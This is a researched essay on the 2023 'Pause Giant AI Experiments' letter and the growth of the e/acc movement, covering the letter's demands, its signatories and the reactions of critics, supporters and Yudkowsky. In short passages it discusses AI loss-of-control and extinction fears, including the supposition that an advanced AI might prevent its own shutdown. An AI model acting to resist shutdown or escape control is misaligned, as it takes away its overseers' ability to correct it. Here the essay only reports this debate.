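# The 2023 AI pause letter and the growth of effective accelerationism

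## What were the pause letter and effective accelerationism?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". Its signatories wanted AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Effective accelerationism, usually shortened to e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack", is a movement whose supporters want technology, and AI above all, to develop as fast as possible. Four pseudonymous Twitter accounts started it in May 2022. By the end of 2023 well-known investors and founders had put "e/acc" in their online profiles, and two insults had become common for people who wanted to slow AI: "doomer", for someone who expects AI to cause catastrophe, and "decel", short for "decelerationist".

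### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its newest large language model, two weeks earlier. A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text and can then write its own. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include all the key companies. If the labs could not arrange one quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

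A model learns during training, a long computation that comes before release, so a pause on training would have left ChatGPT and every other product on the market running. The Future of Life Institute stressed this in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), published three days after the letter's launch. It wrote that it did not want to halt AI research in general and that its request concerned the very small group of companies able to train such models.

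The letter did not define "powerful" or explain how anyone would verify a pause, as Kahn (2023) pointed out in Fortune on the first morning, in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. The institute replied in its FAQ that most researchers accept the total computation in a training run as a fair stand-in for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, which it did not name. It said less about verification, beyond the letter's general call for oversight of large pools of computing power.

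Under the letter's proposal, labs would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols with independent experts, and outside auditors would check that the labs followed them. Systems that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial. Meanwhile, researchers would work on making existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy.

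The signatories also wanted to "accelerate" AI governance. They asked governments for new regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of the most capable systems, and watermarks to help people tell real content from synthetic. They called for a system of audits and certification, legal liability for harm that AI causes, public money for safety research, and institutions strong enough to cope with the economic and political disruption they expected. The institute conceded in its FAQ that nobody could build all this in six months, but it hoped the pause would help gather the political will. On 12 April it published a paper of policy recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*.

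The signatories gave a wider mix of reasons than the letter's later reputation suggests. They first asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, and whether they should automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones. They then raised the more distant fears that nonhuman minds might outsmart and replace humans, and that people might lose control of civilization. The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. The signatories objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". OpenAI had recently written that independent review before training might "at some point" become important, and the signatories replied that this point had arrived.

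The letter ends with the prospect of a long "AI summer" in which society enjoys the systems it already has. As evidence that societies can stop dangerous technologies, the institute listed human cloning, heritable human gene editing, eugenics, and gain-of-function research (experiments that give a virus or other organism new and possibly dangerous abilities). In its FAQ, it also cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted recombinant DNA experiments agreed on rules for resuming them.

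### Who wrote it, who signed it and when

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused nonprofits. According to the institute, the other signatories, including Elon Musk, whose name led most of the headlines, had no part in the drafting and learned of the letter when they were asked to sign. The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had helped found the institute in 2014, and Musk gave it $10 million the following year, according to VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. The Musk Foundation was still a major donor in 2023. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* originally called it the primary donor, but was later corrected. By then Musk also owned Twitter, where e/acc was based.

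Besides Musk, Bengio and Russell, the best-known signatories were the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the politician Andrew Yang and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. In *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, published in TIME, Perrigo (2023) found at least four Google employees among the signatories, three of them from its AI lab DeepMind. Nobody from OpenAI had signed. The name of its chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared briefly, but the entry was fake, as were those for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun.

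The usual figure for the launch is "over 1,100" signatures, which Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), a post on a philosophy news site, recorded on the night of Tuesday, 28 March 2023. Reuters gave more than 1,800 signatures on Friday, 31 March, while VICE, apparently writing in the same week, gave more than 30,000. After fake names appeared, the institute stopped displaying new signatures until it had verified them. The public list therefore ran far behind the number of people who had filled in the form, which is the most likely explanation for the gap. The institute's site now gives a total of 31,810, but none of these numbers is a good measure of how fast support grew.

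The institute's page dates the letter 22 March 2023, and many later accounts repeat that date, but the letter became public about a week later, on 28 and 29 March. VICE put publication on Tuesday 28 March. Perrigo's article went up at 04:01 UTC on 29 March, one minute past midnight in New York, which looks very much like the end of a press embargo. The organizers' press release, carried by the Australian newswire AAP (2023), invited journalists to a question-and-answer session that same Wednesday, and *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer* (2023), from Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded, also gives 29 March. The institute confirmed the embargo and complained that someone had shared the text on social media too early, which is how the false names got in. It did not say how early, but news coverage began on the night of 28 March, so an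 e/acc post from, say, 25 March is almost certainly not a reaction to the letter.

The labs did not pause. Six months later, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that this had not surprised him, and that tech executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom".

### Effective accelerationism

The accounts behind e/acc were Beff Jezos, bayeslord, zestular and creatine_cycle. The best known became Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. In December 2023 Forbes identified the person behind that account as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. On 31 May 2022 creatine_cycle tweeted about having "just invented a new philosophy with the boys", and zestular supplied the name in a reply and a definition in a newsletter. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* reproduces all three. Beff Jezos later admitted that the announcement was partly a "shitpost", a deliberately unserious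 provocation, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name is a pun on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it also reflects a disagreement with that movement. Effective altruists give money to the charities they judge most effective, whereas Beff Jezos, in a post that Mother Jones quotes, called charity a waste and recommended investing in inspiring startups.

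The other half of the name comes from accelerationism, an older family of theories most closely linked to the British philosopher Nick Land. Land sees capitalism as a force that is remaking society in a direction of its own. He thinks nobody should restrain it, and he is not much troubled if humans fail to survive the process. The slash comes from Twitter, which already had several "/acc" factions before 2022, including left, right and "unconditional" ones. Beff Jezos and bayeslord acknowledged the debt to Land in a footnote to their July 2022 *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, but they and zestular were far more hopeful about where the process leads. Their core claim is roughly that technology and markets drive each other forward in a process that nobody can stop, and that trying to stall it carries its own dangers. They therefore want people to speed it up, toward a "technocapital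 singularity" at which its growth outruns anything humans can foresee or direct. In their view, intelligence and consciousness, in human bodies or in machines, could then flourish and spread beyond Earth.

### AI safety advocacy and effective altruism

On the other side are AI safety and AI safety advocacy, which people often confuse. AI safety is a field of research into how to build AI systems that do what people intend, and how to prevent disasters when they do not. AI safety advocacy is the public effort to have AI slowed, regulated or made safer because of severe risks, including human extinction. The pause letter is one example. Another came in July 2026, when 1,134 employees of leading AI labs asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

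Effective altruism, or EA, is a broader movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide where money or effort does the most good. Many focus on global health or poverty rather than AI. Others focus on preventing human extinction, because it would also prevent every future generation from existing, and they work on AI because they think it is one of the likelier causes of extinction.

For decades research on the dangers of AI was a tiny field, and The New Atlantis credits its survival to effective altruists and to the rationalists, an internet community devoted to clear thinking. The success of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought in people from outside both groups, such as Tristan Harris, a former Google employee known for criticizing social media, who signed the pause letter. Wozniak and Harari are not known as effective altruists either. Effective altruists were themselves divided over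 the letter. On their forum, some said they had signed it and hoped for a global moratorium, while others feared that it came too early and that the public would take it for a false alarm and pay less attention next time.

Journalists mostly dropped these distinctions in late 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Altman and reinstated him within a week. In Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, the philosopher Émile Torres described the standard framing, which is that effective altruists want to slow progress toward human-level AI and accelerationists want to speed it up. Molly White went further in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* and treated both as thin philosophical justifications for Silicon Valley's usual impulses. This shorthand makes the evidence harder to interpret. When an e/acc account mocks "EA", the target may be the pause letter, charity,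 or a San Francisco social circle that the writer finds annoying, and only some of that mockery counts as opposition to AI safety advocacy.

### Two questions

The pause letter cannot have created e/acc, which was already ten months old when the letter came out, but it may have been a catalyst that sped up the movement's growth in 2023. ChatGPT had been out for four months by then and GPT-4 for two weeks, and either could have drawn people to a pro-AI movement without the letter. A rise in the label's use after March 2023 is therefore weak evidence by itself that the letter contributed. The evidence would be stronger if people who adopted the label gave the letter as their reason, or if the rise began in the days right after 28 March.

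The other question is whether e/acc defined itself mainly against AI safety advocacy. Its name, a jab at effective altruism, suggests that it did, but zestular's first newsletter is mostly about consciousness, markets and the stars. The movement could have opposed its critics without forming its ideas in response to them.

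## How far had the movement grown before the letter?

By late March 2023 e/acc was still small, but it had been growing for months and had attracted at least two famous people, the investor Marc Andreessen and the musician Grimes. Much of the common account of its early size comes from the memories of its founders, who had reason to favor a story of humble beginnings. Tweets, newsletters and recordings from the time are more reliable but scarcer.

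### Late nights on Twitter

The founders developed their ideas in Spaces, live audio conversations on Twitter that any user can join. In a March 2023 Space, bayeslord remembered talking with Beff Jezos at 3 or 4 in the morning to an audience of five or ten people, "maybe 20", according to diyhpl.us' rough transcript, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). About nine days later, in the Space covered by diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc* (2023), bayeslord said the audience was five people at 2am.

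These are recollections of events about a year old, and the detail of a tiny audience in the middle of the night may have been exaggerated in retelling. Sources from the time confirm that the Spaces took place, but not how many people came. In their July 2022 *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord invited readers to follow them on Twitter because they "often host Twitter spaces" on these ideas. Beff Jezos later gave the same order of events in AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, saying that the Spaces came first, followed by some notes, a blog post, and then another post with more of the principles.

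The May 2022 announcement drew praise, criticism and confusion, according to The New Atlantis. Several users asked what e/acc was. The political scientist Samo Burja complained that "accelerationism" had become a buzzword, and Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who often criticizes the tech industry, called the people behind e/acc "absolutely bonkers".

Know Your Meme, a website that catalogs internet jokes, collected some of the tweets that followed and recorded how many likes they had by about April 2023.

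| Date | Tweet | Likes |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June 2022 | A joke design for an e/acc flag | 211 |
| 16 October 2022 | A joke that a shortage of Adderall, a stimulant, was a blow to e/acc | 176 |
| 17 October 2022 | A complaint about an e/acc supporter at a meetup | 214 |
| 30 January 2023 | A meme mocking calls to use less energy | 1,109 |
| 8 March 2023 | Grimes asks for "aligned acceleration" and far more safety research | 4,206 |
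| 10 March 2023 | A joke about a young engineer who believes LessWrong until he reads e/acc tweets | 1,190 |

Each tweet from 2023 drew more than five times as many likes as any of those from 2022, although the older ones had had longer to collect them. This suggests growing interest, but six tweets are a small sample, and the site's editors picked them, presumably favoring popular ones. Grimes also had a large following of her own, so her total is weak evidence of how many people cared about e/acc.

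The jokes may be better evidence than the likes. The 10 March joke works only if readers know that LessWrong, a forum where people had worried about AI for years, and e/acc stand for opposite views. Its author expected enough readers to know this, and the joke's 178,500 views suggest that was reasonable. According to the October complaint, e/acc supporters were at parties as well as on Twitter. Its author had met one who explained that the point was to let robots murder everyone and explore the galaxy without us.

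bayeslord said that the label "went viral" and that its rapid success had surprised the founders. Amjad Masad, who runs the programming company Replit and was an early sympathizer, called it "super viral". But about 200 likes is modest for a tweet, so if e/acc went viral in 2022, it did so among people who already followed one another. By March 2023, one of the four founders, zestular, who had coined the name, had also drifted away. When he came up in conversation, one speaker said he was "lost to the wind", and bayeslord said he was in an "off-cycle" from Twitter.

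People outside that circle could easily have missed e/acc. *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)*, a LessWrong post apparently written just after the pause letter, mentions "murmurs" about a recently formed philosophy. Its author had found the founders' newsletter but thought that most e/acc discussion consisted of memes on Twitter. LessWrong was among e/acc's favorite targets, so if one of its users was only now asking what the movement was, the general public had almost certainly not heard of it.

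### FTX, ChatGPT and an interview about the end of the world

Several events had already intensified the dispute between e/acc and its opponents. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was among the best-known donors to effective altruism, and Molly White wrote in Citation Needed that many people outside Silicon Valley first heard of effective altruism through his rise and fall.

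The accelerationists saw FTX's collapse as vindication. bayeslord said it had badly embarrassed effective altruists and ended their hopes of gaining influence over Western governments, since Bankman-Fried could no longer spend heavily on elections. Masad thought effective altruists had then retreated from a complete theory of ethics to a narrower fear of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches humans at most kinds of mental work. These accounts come from opponents, and some effective altruists had worked on AI for years before FTX failed. If Masad was even partly right, the bankruptcy pushed the quarrel toward AI just as the public was becoming interested in it.

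ChatGPT came out on 30 November, within weeks of the bankruptcy. The New Atlantis credits it with making AI safety researchers the unlikely public face of a controversy. bayeslord expected it to help accelerationists more, arguing that most Americans would see ChatGPT as a handy tool for writing things they did not feel like writing, and would grow attached to it. Accelerationists might then need to do very little persuading themselves.

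It is unclear how much of e/acc's growth came from ChatGPT. The popular meme of 30 January fits the timing, but it was about energy use, not AI. Masad also insisted that e/acc was "not about AI at all" and said it appealed to people in Silicon Valley who were tired of hearing that everything, even their gas stoves, was dangerous. Some of e/acc's audience may have had little interest in language models.

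On 20 February 2023, the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless released *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had warned for many years that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. In the opening clip, he says that the technology of the day could not end the world by itself, but that some of the money going "blindly and helplessly" into AI would probably accomplish something.

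The interview reached well beyond Yudkowsky's usual readers. LessWrong users published *Full Transcript* because the episode had "gotten a lot of traction". The YouTube version, posted by Bankless (2023), has at least 294,537 views, though some may date from after the letter. Scott Alexander, a blogger close to the rationalist community, linked to a new Yudkowsky video, almost certainly this one, in Astral Codex Ten's *Links For March 2023* (2023). He thought nothing in it would surprise readers of Yudkowsky's earlier work, but the people in the video "sure seemed surprised", which made him reconsider how useful it might be to spread the word.

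People on both sides therefore concluded from the Bankless interview that Yudkowsky's message could reach a large new audience. Masad said it had "really freaked people out". He predicted in mid-March that Yudkowsky would go mainstream that year or the next, that The New York Times would write about him, and that an appearance on Lex Fridman's popular podcast would speed this up.

### Marc Andreessen asks whether he is e/acc

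Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. His Space with the e/acc founders probably took place on Friday, 3 March 2023. During it, Masad mentioned that "the weights" had gone onto BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, that same day. He meant the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had given only to approved researchers. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. CyberScoop reported that a download link had appeared on the forum 4chan on a Friday, which fits 3 March. The tweet linked to the Space dates from 26 February, going by the time encoded in its ID number, but bayeslord may have posted it ahead of time.

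Andreessen said he was not sure he was a "full effective accelerationist" and asked the others to judge. He said that most accelerationists on the left or right wanted to speed things up in order to break them, whereas he wanted more technology and economic growth for the benefits they bring. He argued that stagnation since the 1970s had made politics a fight over shares of a fixed pie, and that the remedy was to "slam the throttle forward as hard as possible". He asked whether that was e/acc, and Beff Jezos replied, "Nailed it."

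The exchange supports one part of the founders' story. bayeslord often said that e/acc had named beliefs that many people already held, and Andreessen does seem to have come to the movement with his beliefs fully formed. He also knew the older accelerationism well enough to summarize Nick Land's ideas at length when they came up. He didn't need the founders or the pause letter to convince him, and he was asking about the label more than three weeks before the letter came out.

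The speakers were also worried about restrictions on training AI. When someone asked what the "decels" were proposing, bayeslord mentioned licenses for training models and for holding large amounts of data or computing power. Masad brought up limits on GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in AI. bayeslord called such controls a "massive risk", since chips are so hard to make that their supply chain is the most fragile part of the enterprise. Andreessen thought the European Union might be receptive to ideas like Yudkowsky's. Asked how to stop that, he suggested warning people, building the technology before rules were in place, or settling in for "a long war".

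The accelerationists had an argument against controls on AI training ready before the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause, but they did not expect such controls soon. bayeslord said it was hard to convince American regulators that the subject mattered at all, though the idea was becoming more respectable and the United States had already restricted exports of advanced chips.

The language was already heated, too. Andreessen compared AI safety thinkers to Lenin, who was an obscure writer in exile until the German government put him on a train to Russia. He asked what might make the dispute violent and argued that someone who truly believed the world was ending would do anything to stop it. Beff Jezos answered that e/acc supporters and effective altruists went to the same parties and got along, and bayeslord disavowed any violence in e/acc's name.

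Masad told other supporters that e/acc was interesting but "still kind of a nerdy thing", and that it had no meme that could compete with the idea of AI killing everyone. This is probably the most reliable description of the movement's reach at that point, because as a supporter he had reason to make it sound bigger.

### A podcast debate and a warning from Grimes

On 11 March the founders, bayeslord and Beff Jezos, appeared on Moment of Zen, a podcast for people in the tech industry, to argue for e/acc. In the episode, *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023), they spoke for over two hours with the hosts Erik Torenberg and Dan Romero and the AI entrepreneur Nathan Labenz. The program lists a quarter of an hour on how e/acc differs from effective altruism, a segment on why AI safety is "the wrong frame", and, after about an hour, a long stretch of objections to e/acc and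 arguments for AI safety. Other segments dealt with transhumanism and whether people would "botch AI like we botched nuclear". Andreessen recommended the episode on Twitter the same day and praised its "superb quality", according to upcarta (2023), a website that collects such recommendations.

The Space with Grimes seems to have followed within a day or so, since bayeslord referred to the podcast as one "we just did" and the transcript is dated 12 March. Grimes, who has children with Elon Musk, said that frightened people kept asking her to do something about AI or to change his mind. She described herself as "anti-doomer" and thought that she and the founders agreed on most things, but she objected to how they talked.

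Grimes said e/acc was telling people that trying to stop the train was futile, and that this was frightening nonprofit staff into demanding the government regulation its founders wanted to avoid. She had begged a powerful lobbyist not to push for top-down rules, and the lobbyist had been alarmed specifically by things the founders had said. She said attacks on "doomers" also led curious newcomers to read them, and the newcomers would find far more writing about doom than about optimism. She warned that jokes meant for a small group change their meaning when a large one reads them. Several people had been alarmed enough to send her a recent tweet in which bayeslord presented the choice as acceleration or Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

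When Beff Jezos asked whether accelerationism had come up among regulators yet, Grimes said, "I think it's about to." bayeslord had seen no sign of it. Besides the lobbyist and the fears of people she knew, Grimes mentioned that the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had brought the subject up the year before, to little effect, and that she thought Tristan Harris had just been talking to the government. This is thin evidence that e/acc in particular was causing a backlash, and Yudkowsky's interview is a more obvious source of the same fears. Her evidence about Silicon Valley was stronger. At parties, she said, people who merely wanted researchers to understand how AI systems work now felt they had to apologize first and explain that they were not doomers. If so, e/acc or the mood around it was already affecting what people felt able to say, at least at the parties Grimes attended.

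The founders denied that they opposed safety work. bayeslord saw nothing wrong with alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend, and praised the AI company Anthropic for trying to understand how its models work internally. Beff Jezos said that as an engineer he wanted AI that worked. They disagreed more sharply over who should have the technology. Masad was delighted that LLaMA now ran on an ordinary laptop, and complained that safety worries had deprived the public of three years of progress. Grimes replied that a few days without a disaster proved little, and that giving everyone such tools also meant giving them to psychopaths.

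She raised the possibility of slowing AI slightly while speeding up other things, such as improving human intelligence through better schools, genetics and brain implants. Beff Jezos welcomed work on human enhancement but thought markets should decide how to divide the money. About two weeks before the pause letter, then, he turned down a mild, friendly request to slow AI.

He also refused to tone down the attacks on Yudkowsky, and saw no reason to now that the movement had some traction. The founders, he said, were "just some anons on twitter", while executives at companies worth billions of dollars listened to Yudkowsky's followers. He said e/acc had to resist the "doomer" message because it had gone out "at industrial scale" in "the past few weeks" and become very popular. He was probably referring to the Bankless interview, which had come out less than three weeks earlier. He cannot have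 meant the letter, which was not yet public. Grimes said that the argument had spread beyond its own small circle and was "starting to hit civilians now".

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, two days after the date on the Grimes transcript. ChatGPT users could soon try it for $20 a month, according to a guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking at the time. The release came too late to explain Andreessen's interest, the podcast debate or the argument with Grimes, but it was so close to the pause letter that anyone who discovered e/acc that spring probably heard about the model and the letter at nearly the same time.

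## Who opposed the letter, and what did accelerationists do with it?

The pause letter drew heavy criticism from its first day, mostly from people who were not accelerationists. On 30 March, Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) described a tech industry split between boosters and skeptics, with AI's critics themselves divided. The same day, *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023) listed five objections in Fortune. Some critics thought the letter exaggerated what AI could do, and some thought it ignored harms that AI was already causing. Others said that companies would never agree to stop making money, that China would keep going and take the lead, or that governments should not get into the habit of halting new technologies. None of the critics Meyer quoted belonged to e/acc.

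### Critics who thought the letter was hype

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, was among the first to object. On 28 March she tweeted that the letter was "dripping with #AIHype", and the tweet gained over 1,400 likes in two days, according to Know Your Meme's *Open Letter to Pause AI*. The signatories had written that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". Bender thought this was false and that it helped AI companies, because warnings that a product is dangerously powerful help to sell it. She wanted policymakers to look at how people use technology to concentrate power.

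The letter had cited in its support "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 paper on large language models that Bender wrote with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. On Friday 31 March the four published a joint reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, through DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They blamed present harms on the people and corporations that deploy AI, and called for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege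 that some of us don't have."

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a similar case with more specific examples. They listed misinformation from careless use of chatbots, companies using artists' and writers' work without paying them, and security risks such as leaks of personal data. They thought the letter offered nothing to reduce these problems.

The four authors also objected to the Future of Life Institute's longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to the welfare of far-future generations. In a passage that Axbom (2023) quoted the same day, they described a longtermist future of enhanced "posthumans", space colonies and trillions of digital people, and expressed dismay that so many computing professionals had signed the letter. The founders of e/acc hope for a very similar future, so the objection applies to them too. Gebru,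 an early critic of e/acc, and her co-authors wanted more control over AI companies, so they were not e/acc's allies even though they attacked the same letter.

### Researchers who thought a pause would do harm

Andrew Ng, who founded the online school DeepLearning.AI, and Meta's Yann LeCun opposed the pause. Ng called it "a terrible idea" on Twitter within about a day of the letter's publication. On 7 April the two gave an online talk, *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023), which drew thousands of viewers, according to VentureBeat's *Titans of AI industry Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun oppose call*.

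Ng mainly argued that a pause could not work, because labs and countries were competing too hard to stop voluntarily and a compulsory pause would mean governments halting a technology they did not understand. Meanwhile, people would lose the benefits of better models in education and health care. He also doubted that six months would make much difference if human-level AI was 30 or 50 years away.

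LeCun argued that governments should regulate products and leave research alone. He compared a halt on research to the Ottoman Empire's resistance to the printing press, which he blamed for the empire's intellectual decline. He also thought it was too early to make human-level AI safe because nobody knew how to build it, and asked how anyone could design seat belts for a car that did not exist. Still, he had "no question" that AI would match or surpass people in every domain within the next few decades, according to *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*.

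LeCun's distinction between research and products is a weaker objection to the letter than it first appears, because later in the talk he said that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development, not research. By his own account, then, the letter was aimed mostly at the kind of work he was willing to see governments regulate, although he had in mind rules on what reaches the public and the letter was about training. Ng said he would welcome more safety research, transparency, auditing and public funding, all of which the letter called for.

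Ng had a better reply to the signatories' favorite precedent, the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. The biologists' fear of disaster was plausible because a new virus could escape and no government could switch it off. Ng saw no comparable route to disaster for AI and pointed out that governments could order companies to shut down their servers. This works only if the AI cannot prevent the shutdown, which people who fear a loss of control dispute.

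The following week, Ng called the proposal a "wake-up call" in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (2023). He was disappointed that "AI doomsayers" had told their story so much better than the optimists, and urged readers to stand up for a realistic view of the technology. This is the clearest appeal in these weeks for AI's supporters to organize in response to the letter, and it came from a mainstream computer scientist. Ng ended by thanking Bender and Narayanan for criticizing AI hype and exaggerated fears. He and Bender agreed that talk of runaway AI was a form of hype, but they agreed on little else about the subject.

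### Founders, investors and open-source supporters

Many businesspeople thought a pause was unrealistic. Tim Hwang runs FiscalNote, which was letting ChatGPT draw on its data. He thought the signatories had valid concerns but that it was "somewhat impractical" to tell an entire industry to stop making money. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the cloud storage company Box, complained that the letter contained no actual proposals, which was unfair because it called for audits and new regulators. Bill Gates and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also opposed the pause, according to ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to ‘Pause’ on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023).

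Others suspected the motives behind the letter. The cryptocurrency investor Peter Vessenes thought it would rally public support for OpenAI and its allies as they strengthened their position. In *The AI 'Pause' Proposal Is Deceptive and Alarmingly Hazardous* (2023), he argued that a handful of billionaires should not decide what is safe for the world. The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis was just as suspicious, but thought OpenAI's rivals would gain instead. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, he pointed out that a ban on anything stronger than GPT-4 would stop OpenAI from advancing while its rivals caught up, and that some of those rivals employed people who had signed the letter.

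Spinellis's version fits the letter's wording better, since the letter set the limit at OpenAI's best model and nobody from OpenAI had signed. Vessenes's worry is more plausible for what might follow the pause, because large companies can afford licenses and audits more easily than small ones.

That worry was strongest among people who wanted to run AI on their own computers. One of them started a discussion of the letter in *Culture War Roundup for the week of March 27, 2023* (2023), a thread on the political forum The Motte. The poster was delighted with GPT4All, a chatbot small enough for an ordinary computer, but feared that regulation would soon keep "commoners" from having stronger ones. The poster wanted "as many competitive superhuman AIs as possible" and expected a pause to give the state time to take control of the technology. Someone replied that powerful interests wanted everybody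 else to slow down, and that a tiny chance of human extinction was better than sleepwalking into despotism.

These two came much closer to e/acc than Bender or Ng did, though neither used the label in those posts. The first poster still thought the letter's "AI summer", with progress spread over many years, would be "not bad at all", but did not believe it would happen.

In March 2023, libertarians and industry groups also argued for continuing AI development, apparently without drawing on effective accelerationism. Reason's *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'* argued that people advance by trial and error and would do so with AI too. Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, said that "Skynet is not on the horizon". The center, part of an industry-funded think tank, wanted the United States to speed up AI development.

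### Yudkowsky asks for much more

On 29 March, as news of the letter spread, TIME published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky that asked for far more than a pause. He respected the people who had signed the letter and thought a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but he had not signed because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

He expected that if anyone built an AI much smarter than people under anything like current conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He thought such an AI would probably not care about human life, because nobody knew how to make it care, and learning how could take 30 years or more. Researchers could not learn by trial and error as they do in other fields, because the first serious failure would kill everyone.

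| | Pause letter | Yudkowsky's article |
|---|---|---|
| How long | At least six months | Indefinitely |
| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All large training runs, and the large computer clusters that run them |
| Who must stop | All AI labs | Everyone, including governments and militaries |
| How to enforce it | A public, verifiable pause, or a government moratorium if labs do not act quickly | Tracking of all GPUs sold, a falling limit on computing power, and military force as a last resort |

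Yudkowsky drew the most attention for writing that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent large training runs.

Critics said this was a call for violence. Yudkowsky answered on 30 March that every law and treaty ultimately depends on force, and that he had just been honest about it. The next day he denied having proposed nuclear strikes. He meant that countries should be ready to bomb a dangerous data center with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened to retaliate with nuclear ones. He conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that attacking a country that had not signed would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished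 nuclear reactor in Iraq as a precedent.

Within days, a Fox News correspondent cited the article in a question to the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre. The article also divided people who shared many of Yudkowsky's fears. On the Effective Altruism Forum, in a discussion headed *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, one reader feared that it would alienate people and damage the whole field's credibility. Another thought that bombing Chinese data centers would be suicidal, and that the plan made sense only to someone almost certain that AI would otherwise kill everyone. A third showed the article to four friends with no connection to AI. One accepted the case for drastically slowing AI, and another wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought.

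In *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, probably published on 4 April, Mike Solana, who runs the tech newsletter Pirate Wires, called the letter's signatories "vanilla doomers". The phrase treated them as a milder version of Yudkowsky, although Solana knew that Yudkowsky thought the letter inadequate and had not signed it. Solana's reaction suggests that one commenter was too hopeful in thinking the public was becoming less likely to lump everyone together as "the AI x-risk people" (x-risk means existential risk) now that so many different public figures were discussing the danger. Solana also wrote that Yudkowsky preferred a greater risk of nuclear war to the release of OpenAI's latest chatbot. But GPT-4 was already out, and Yudkowsky's article was about stopping much more than one release.

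The link between the two demands had some basis, since Yudkowsky had called the pause a small step in the right direction. But the letter does not mention military force, and the idea would have horrified many of its signatories. Putting everyone on one scale allowed an opponent to answer a request for a six-month pause by attacking a plan to bomb data centers. Solana ended by telling the doomers that they were going to get someone killed.

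Solana was not a straightforward accelerationist either. He thought AI carried a lot of risk, found parts of the doomers' broader case persuasive, and wanted much more transparency from the companies. He said his earlier writing about AI had angered "atheistic AI utopia people".

### The accelerationists' own reaction

The reactions of e/acc accounts are much harder to document. Know Your Meme collected early posts about the letter from Bender, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and several people making jokes, but none from Beff Jezos, bayeslord or Andreessen. These three may well have posted about it often, so their absence is better evidence that journalists and meme collectors did not yet see e/acc as a side in the argument than that they were silent.

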